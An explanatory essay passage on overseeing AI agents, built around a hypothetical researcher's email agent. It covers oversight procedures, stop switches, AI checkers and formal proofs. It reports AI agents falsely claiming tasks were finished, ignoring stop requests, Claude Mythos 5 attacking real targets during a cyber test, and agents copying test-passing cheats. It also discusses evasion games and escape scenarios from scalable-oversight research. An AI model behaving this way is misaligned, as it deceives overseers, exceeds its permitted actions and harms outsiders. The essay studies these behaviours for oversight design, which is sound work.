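Some of this can happen within a day, but a new job or funder may require rewriting the whole agenda. In terms of meaningful human control, the agent should track Clara's distal reasons, such as her commitment to her students, without needing a proximal reason from her for every email.

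The procedure could cut the time Clara spends on oversight from 53 hours a week, if she approved everything, to less than four. If the triggers send her one item in 20, she gets two an hour, which take her four minutes in total. Over a 40-hour week this comes to 2 hours and 40 minutes, and she spends another hour on inspection on Friday.

The saving is only worthwhile if the triggers pick out the right items. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so agents can tell to some extent when they need help. But an agent that is confident and wrong doesn't ask, any more than a driverless car does. Triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement are safer. For example, a simple program can count how many students the agent has turned away. A firm boundary doesn't depend on the agent's judgement either,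 and like Nora's limit on her builder, it may have almost no downside as long as the agent behaves well.

### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues identify four ways the procedure can fail and assign each to the person or company that should have prevented it.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Whose failure it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | Clara never mentions that students have priority | Clara's |
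| Translation | The system doesn't put the agenda into a form the agent can use | A revised rule never reaches the agent | The provider's |
| Compliance | The agent doesn't act on the agenda | It forwards the manuscript despite the rule | The provider's |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares what the agent did with the agenda | Clara skips her Friday review, or the records are unreadable | Clara's if she skips it, the provider's if the records are at fault |

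These failures can look the same. If a confidential manuscript reaches a journalist, Clara may not know whether her rule was unclear, never reached the agent, or had no effect. The remedy depends on which of these happened. She can fix an unclear rule by rewriting it, but rewriting may not help if the agent ignores a clear one.

Inspection can also fail when the agent's account is wrong. Baum and colleagues cite tests of live agents by Shapira and others, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. Clara should therefore check the sent folder as well as the agent's summary.

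Baum and colleagues doubt that today's agents meet their requirements, which include records a person can actually read and revisions that reliably take effect. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't be overseen properly without this procedure, and the procedure doesn't yet work, people should wait to deploy them. The conclusion is demanding, and most companies are not waiting. Waiting is more reasonable for an agent that decides who gets medical treatment than for one that arranges meetings.

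### Who has to answer for harm

Suppose Clara writes a sensible agenda and inspects the agent's work carefully, but the agent still exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. If responsibility requires control and foresight, nobody seems to be responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues hold that Clara still has to answer for the harm. They rely on an earlier idea of Maximilian Kiener, one of the four, which he calls strict moral answerability. Like some legal offences, it is strict because it doesn't depend on the person having done anything wrong. Clara owes an explanation to the collaborator whose draft leaked. She might justify what happened by showing that nobody acted wrongly, or offer an excuse, for example that the agenda had a gap she couldn't reasonably have known about. She might also show that the harm was outside her responsibilities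 or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can at least apologise. She deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and that nobody has an opportunity to avoid what they can't foresee. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Clara couldn't have stopped this leak when it happened, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, and writing the agenda was one of them.

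This is a good reply for leaks, which any research leader knows can happen. It is less convincing for a kind of harm nobody had thought of, since there would have been no precaution to consider. Baum and colleagues partly avoid the problem by holding Clara answerable only for harms her role required her to guard against. Like Himmelreich's commander, she is answerable for a risk she chose to take.

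The company that supplied the agent may have to answer too. If the agent ignored a clear rule, Clara and the company each owe a full explanation. Baum and colleagues therefore expect too many answerable parties rather than too few. They don't settle who should pay compensation, or how the account would work when several people share an agent or several agents negotiate with each other.

Even if they are right, making Clara answerable doesn't give her any more control. She may have to explain an email she couldn't have stopped. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

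### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own proposal, which is that the procedure's agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions look like evidence of control whether or not anyone has it. Clara could write an agenda once, tick a box every Friday and satisfy her university's auditors.

They reply that their requirements make the pretence easier to recognise. A real agenda includes reasons, while a sham one may only list rules. Real inspection means looking for patterns across many actions. Clara also remains answerable even if her paperwork is in order. They admit that none of this prevents the illusion.

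The reply helps an outsider who is willing to compare the records with what the agent did. It helps less with Clara, who may sincerely believe she is in control because she wrote the rules. She can test this by changing a rule and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, she could tell it to keep two hours a week free for students, then have a few students ask for meetings. If they get the same answers students got before the change, her rules aren't controlling the agent.

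### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does this effectively only by meeting four conditions.

- **Causal power.** They can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
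- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control.** They can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, and give suitable weight to other people's interests.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the system. Someone who checks an AI tool's recommendations on university applications may need only be able to disregard them, while someone who works beside a factory robot may need to be able to stop it instantly.

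The conditions help to explain what went wrong for Anthropic's testers. They had causal power, because they could refuse the command. Most of them approved it anyway, perhaps because their attention had drifted, they didn't recognise the danger, or they wanted to finish the task they were being paid for. Giving them another way to intervene would not have solved any of these problems.

Clara may have trouble meeting the fourth condition. She enjoys having an empty inbox, and every question she makes the agent ask gives her more work. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Making overseers explain themselves can help, but if they have to file a report every time they override the system, they may stop overriding it.

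Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This seems to conflict with the later view that Clara must answer for a leak she couldn't prevent, even though Kevin Baum and Markus Langer worked on both papers. The two views are compatible if they concern different things. Clara may not have been responsible for stopping that email, since she didn't know about it, but she may still owe an explanation for putting the agent to work.

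### Oversight needs something to act through

In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the rule that blocks an attachment is control, because it operates before the harm, and Clara's Friday review is oversight. They point out that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control. A monitor that detects a manuscript about to be sent helps only if something can hold the email back. Review after the fact can repair the harm if the action is reversible, as when a bank discovers a fraudulent payment and takes the money back. Otherwise, it can at most make the next failure less likely.

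When nothing better is available, they suggest a simple measure that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose Clara's Friday review covers half of the agent's messages, she notices 80 percent of the errors in those, and she can correct a quarter of the errors she notices. Her review then repairs 10 percent of all errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25). If she read every message, which would take twice as long, it would repair 20 percent. But suppose the mail system held outgoing messages until the evening and she reviewed them before they left. She could then correct, say, 90 percent of the errors she noticed, and would repair 36 percent of all errors while still reading only half the messages. However, everybody would have to wait until evening for a reply.

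Manheim and Homewood also warn against assuming that a system is under control because there is a "human in the loop". Sometimes that person only ticks a box in what is really an automatic process, and sometimes they can't judge what they are approving. Programmers often don't know how a change to a complex system will affect the rest of it, so watching an agent make the change in real time may not tell them much. A company that relies on human oversight therefore has to show how it deals with each risk.

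People other than the user can also help oversee an agent. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. Clara might correct single messages in real time, the provider's developers might look for patterns across many users and redesign the agent, and a compliance officer at her university might enforce its data rules. The developers are better placed than Clara to find rare faults, but they don't know which of her students she has neglected.

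### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The overseer must be able to:

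- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence. Most of the items in Article 14 concern causal power and knowledge. The warning about over-reliance has some relevance to attention, but nothing in the list would keep an overseer alert or make them care. A provider could supply every item and the customer could still give the job to somebody who is bored and in a hurry. That person's oversight would hardly meet Article 14's further requirement that oversight be effective.

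Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules in advance can help satisfy Article 14, because overseeing an agent by reacting to each of its actions isn't effective. But the article doesn't mention their procedure, and they leave open whether a high-risk agent that fell short of it would break the law.

Clara's agent is probably not high-risk as long as it handles only ordinary correspondence. It probably would be if she also had it sort job applications to her group, since the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

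The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until then, providers don't have to comply with Article 14, so overseers can't rely on it.

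### Asking an agent to stop, and switching it off

A stop button can work in two ways. It may send the agent a message telling it to stop, which works only if the agent reads, understands and obeys it. Or it may cut off something the agent needs, for example by ending the program or revoking its access to the mail account, and this doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

Unlike a switch, a request to stop needs the agent's cooperation, because it reaches the agent the same way as every other instruction. If Clara presses the button because the agent has been ignoring her rules, whatever made it ignore them may make it ignore the request too.

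Asking an agent to stop has advantages when the agent complies. If it is moving a meeting for five people, it can finish telling them before it stops, and then report what remains to be done. If Clara cuts off its access halfway, two of them may turn up at the old time. This is one reason the law calls for a halt in a safe state. A sensible arrangement is to ask the agent to stop, and have its access end automatically if it is still working a minute later.

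Some evidence suggests that agents don't always honour requests. *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) reports that in tests with deliberately adversarial tasks, agents often treated signals to stop as preferences rather than as binding.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the problem when they noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems.

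In October, AISI (2026) reported that when researchers replayed the most serious case in a simulation, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test didn't make it attack less often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people were simulated. The paper also reports similar results in models from other companies.

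In this study, the model received information that should have made it stop and could state the right conclusion when asked, but it went ahead anyway. The study didn't test a stop command, but the result is relevant to one because a request to stop is also text that should change what the agent does next. So if Clara asks her agent whether it understands a rule and gets a perfect answer, she has learned little about whether it will follow the rule.

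The rate of 9 in 43 does not measure how often an ordinary office agent misbehaves, because AISI had given the model a hacking task and removed its safeguards. The model was also right that the replays were simulations, though its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still think evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence. The original incident supports them, because the model reasoned the same way then and was wrong. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know what they would do if they believed the target was real.

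AISI's main practical conclusion was that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default, because a model without a connection can't reach outsiders.

An agent may ignore a request to stop and carry on with its task even if it has no desire to survive. It is less certain whether agents would actively resist being switched off. In their review of older models, Uuk and colleagues judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", based on a few studies in narrow experimental settings.

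Clara also needs a switch that the agent can't override. If she gave the agent administrator rights over her account, it may be able to restore its own access. Revoking access to the mailbox won't cancel messages that the agent has already scheduled on another service. A person also has to decide when to use the switch. If Clara is on a ten-hour flight when a collaborator complains about a leaked draft, someone else needs to know that the switch exists, have permission to use it, and be willing to leave her inbox unanswered until she lands.

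## Using AI systems to check other AI systems

AI systems can produce more work than people can check. In an update on its search for security flaws, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them serious. By then, outside security firms and occasionally Anthropic had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious ones, and 91 percent were real. About 4,450 reports of serious flaws still needed to be assessed. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes that finding flaws is now easy to scale, and that verifying and fixing them has become the bottleneck.

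People add AI checkers when work is too fast, too long or too hard for them to review. Clara's agent works too fast for her to review all its emails, but she can judge any one of them, so she can test a checker by reading a sample of the emails it passed. She can't test a checker this way on work that is too hard for her, such as a proof in a branch of mathematics she never studied, because she can't tell whether the checker was right.

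### One checker

Suppose Clara has a second AI system review everything her agent is about to do and hold anything suspicious for her to review. She directly controls the instructions she gives each system and what happens to the items the checker holds. For everything else, she relies on one intermediary to watch another. The checker can fail in the same ways as Ruth's chauffeur. For example, it may misunderstand what Clara considers confidential, or fail to recognise a manuscript whose title has changed.

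Even so, the checker could save her a lot of time. Her agent handles about 1,600 items in a 40-hour week. If 1 percent of them are mistakes, and the checker catches 90 percent of those and wrongly holds 2 percent of the rest, it holds about 46 items a week. She can review these in an hour and a half, while reviewing everything would take 53 hours, and only one or two mistakes a week get past the checker.

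But about 32 of the 46 are false alarms. After a few weeks of these, Clara may start releasing items without reading them properly, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. If she releases half of the real mistakes that the checker flags, about nine of the 16 go out, even though the checker still catches 90 percent of mistakes.

She could instead let the checker block items without asking her. Her lapses of attention would then do no harm, but about 32 harmless items a week would be blocked, and she wouldn't find out unless somebody complained.

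### When the checker is the weaker system

A checker may be less capable than the system it checks. A company might even prefer an older, weaker model as the checker if it has used that model for longer and has more reason to trust it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones by having language models play against each other in four games. One side, called Houdini, tried to evade oversight, and the other, called the Guard, tried to stop it.

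The researchers rated each model as a Guard and as a Houdini, using the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Houdini's rating is d points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

so a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. They then worked out how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The table shows how often they estimate that oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

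| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers to a question | Judges which answer is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Secretly eliminates villagers, one each night | Five villagers try to identify it and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | Inspects the program and flags it | 10.0% |
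| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to prevent the escape | 9.4% |

Debate has the best figure, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 percent of the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win. The figure for backdoors is surprisingly low, since even the strongest Houdinis won only slightly more than half their games against the weakest Guards. The researchers presumably got it by extending the trend to larger gaps than those in the games they ran.

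The differences between the games are more informative than the exact rates. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters didn't get better at misleading them. With backdoors, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

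The researchers used models from early 2025 and instructed them to misbehave. Acting out an escape in a story narrated by another model is also very different from escaping, so the rates are a poor guide to what would happen with a real system.

### A ladder of overseers

People could also close a large gap in several steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model checks one that is stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances:

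P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each step easier but creates more places to fail. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game. The formula then gives these chances of success.

| Number of steps | If equally able sides each win half the time | If the overseer beats an equally able opponent 99% of the time |
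|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 87% |

In the even game, a ladder only lowers the chance of success. In the other game, four steps raise it from 50 to 88 percent, and further steps lower it. Engels and colleagues found more generally that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage over an equally able opponent. A ladder can therefore only increase an advantage the overseer already has.

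The success rates for the four games are already based on the best number of steps. They are also partly theoretical, because the researchers tested only single steps and calculated how a series of steps would perform.

People would probably have to repeat the process. Suppose each new generation of models needs a new ladder, each ladder has a 10 percent chance of failing, and any failure is permanent. The chance that people are still in control falls below half after seven generations (0.9⁷ is about 0.48).

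A person at the bottom of a ladder directly controls only the first overseer. In a ladder with four steps, there are four systems between the person and the strongest system, and each of the four has to understand what the person wants well enough to check for it.

### Two checkers with the same blind spot

The ladder calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the ladder as a whole may work more often than the calculation suggests, because the failures are concentrated in fewer attempts. But when people use several checkers as backups for one another, shared failures make the checking less reliable, because a backup helps only if it works when another checker fails.

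Suppose a program contains 1,000 faults and a checker catches 90 percent of them, leaving 100. An equally good second checker then reads the same program. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, it catches 90 of the remaining 100 and leaves 10. If it misses exactly the same faults, all 100 remain and the second checker adds nothing. If it misses half of what the first one missed, 50 remain. Two checkers can also do better than independent ones, because no faults remain if each catches everything the other misses.

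It is hard to tell from the checkers' reports which of these has happened. If the two are independent, each reports 900 faults, and 810 faults appear in both reports. The second checker found 90 percent of the faults the first one found, so it is reasonable to infer that it found about 90 percent of all the faults, and that there are about 1,000 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. But if the checkers have the same blind spot, the same 900 faults appear in both reports, and this reasoning wrongly suggests that there are only 900 and that the checkers found them all.

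Two checkers may share a blind spot because they run on the same model, or on models that learned from similar data. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may be correlated. The person giving the instructions can cause the same problem. If Clara forgets to mention that grant proposals are confidential, two completely different models may both let one through.

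One way to find out is to plant known faults and count how many both checkers miss, although this only measures the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant. Clara can also use checkers that work in different ways. A simple program that counts how many students the agent has turned away can't read an email, but it can reveal a pattern that a language model reading one email at a time would miss.

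### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents doing the work may not fail independently either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code specially to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

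When agents worked alone, 7 percent of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their earlier code, with each entry labeled to show whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Someone who had tested these agents one at a time would have badly misjudged how a team behaves. If four agents each independently cheat 7 percent of the time, all four cheat on about one in 42,000 tasks. But if one agent gets a cheat accepted and the other three see it, each of those three cheats 94 percent of the time, so all three cheat about 83 percent of the time.

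Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem. But in a different experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record.

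Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the code, and the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so using one model for both jobs didn't stop it from catching nearly all the cheats here. Like Mythos 5, the model misbehaved even though it could recognise misbehaviour when asked to judge it. These cheats were probably easy to recognise, though, because code written to pass a particular test often names the test's input.

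The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but they stayed in the record, where other workers could copy them. Of the 172 workers who then saw one there, 59 also cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

The timing of a correction also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record already showed it as accepted.

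Vaid's results are good evidence against assuming that agents fail independently when they can see each other's work. Checkers that can read each other's verdicts might influence one another in a similar way, though the results don't show that checkers miss the same faults. It seems sensible to hide each checker's verdict from the others until all of them have finished.

The results may not apply equally to other models. About 80 percent of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

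### Checking the product instead of the producer

An AI system's honesty matters much less if people can check its work without trusting it. The best example is a formal proof, which is written in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because it does no harm if they make things up. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program and extremely hard to fool. In the terms Engels and colleagues use, proof checking is a game that strongly favours the Guard, however capable the Houdini is.

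Proof-checking software can check proofs too long for any human reviewer. In 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude produced 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need 150 days to finish, but the software can check the lines without anyone reading them.

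People can use the same method on software. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs during this work that had gone undetected for years.

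A person who uses this method can control the outcome without trusting the AI system as a passenger trusts a chauffeur. They choose the statement to prove and run the checker, which responds to a proof as predictably as a thermostat responds to temperature. The AI system does a huge amount of work to find the proof, and the person may not understand any of it. As long as the checker works and the statement is the right one, the worst that can happen if the system's work is careless, wrong or deceptive is that it fails to produce a proof.

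### Whether it was the right statement

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of names, and asks an AI system to prove that the output is always in alphabetical order. The AI system could give a valid proof for a useless program that throws the list away and returns an empty one, since an empty list is never out of order.

The software proofs have limits of this kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specific ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error. They don't show that its output is correct, so a compression library could pass even if it always returned the wrong file.

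OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that these requirements came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Because Claude didn't invent the requirements, it had less opportunity to choose ones that were easy to prove. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published specification. That is a much stronger guarantee than not crashing, though a person still has to decide whether the specification describes what users need.

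In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that a valid proof needs no further review, but that people still have to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker itself. Keles wants people to state which property has been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Even after extensive expert review, bugs were found in two famous examples of such software, the compiler CompCert and the operating system kernel seL4. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, similarly find that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the assumptions.

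The faulty tests in Vaid's experiments checked the programs rather than the agents that wrote them. One test required the wrong answer, so the tests rejected every correct program and accepted ones that cheated. The agents then treated passing the tests as permission to cheat.

Some requirements are hard to state exactly. Keles compares software to a car, in which the engine has well-defined requirements but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. Clara's university could perhaps prove that its mail system never sends a file marked confidential to an outside address. That proof wouldn't help if nobody had marked the manuscript, or if the agent pasted its text into an email. Her rule that students come first is much more like the seat, because it is hard to define precisely enough to prove that a system follows it.

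Proof checking still makes the human's job far easier. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for each compiled program. A person can ignore all of them and judge only the few things that could make them worthless, a task that may be difficult but is short.

### Keeping control at a higher level

Clara might not mind losing control of her emails if her students still get the help they need. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) think that discussions of AI focus too much on controlling the systems and too little on whether people can get what they care about. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does.

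Reliable success was already part of control as earlier sections used the word, but Chin and colleagues put more weight on choosing the goals. They set out four requirements for a person or group to be in control:

1. They can set goals, and change them when circumstances change.
2. They have a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
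3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, as Ashby's law requires.
4. The people and systems that work for them have goals that fit well enough with their own.

A delivery company can meet these requirements without controlling how its drivers steer or carry parcels. It controls whether the parcels arrive on time, and if a road closes, it can send them by another route. On this view, someone can control a large goal without controlling the smaller goals that serve it.

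Chin and colleagues also describe a conflict between the last two requirements. Giving the company's drivers more freedom lets them deal with more surprises, but also gives them more opportunity to pursue their own goals. Strict rules make them more predictable but less able to cope. Similarly, an AI checker may miss a new kind of fault if Clara lets it look only for the ones on her list.

It seems right that control at a lower level isn't always worth keeping, but once people have delegated every lower level, their control at the top may exist only in name. When the British king opens Parliament, he reads out what "my government" will do from a speech that his ministers wrote. Clara could end up in a similar position if her agent answers the mail, a checker reviews it, another system summarises the week, and another drafts changes to her agenda for her to approve. She would still officially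 set the goals, but if the summary were wrong, she wouldn't know that anything needed to change.

Chin and colleagues can reply that this arrangement fails their second requirement, because Clara no longer has a working control loop. They list distorted information as one of the ways people lose control. In their view, high-level control can survive if the person keeps a reliable way to see results and respond to them. Clara could do this without reading every email. For example, she could have lunch with her students once a month and ask whether anyone answers their messages. That is slow and imprecise, but what the students tell her doesn't pass through the systems she is trying to check.

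A harder problem is that Chin and colleagues' definition lets people appear to be in control by wanting less. They let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as attainable and reliable. If Clara gradually gives up on everything her AI systems do badly, she will achieve all her remaining goals. They do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a way to lose control, but Clara may find it hard to tell whether she is doing that or being realistic.

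It also matters whether people could take back what they have delegated. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, because they may still have real decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Clara has all of these at first, since she can switch off the agent and answer her own mail. But Chin and colleagues note that people's decision-making skills may decline after long use of AI. In five years, Clara may also have twice as much mail and no human assistant who knows how the group works.

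The more tasks an organisation delegates to AI systems, the harder it is to take them all back. A university might be able to take back any one of a hundred tasks within a week, but not all hundred at once. If they all run on the same model, a serious fault in that model could force the university to take back all of them at the same time.
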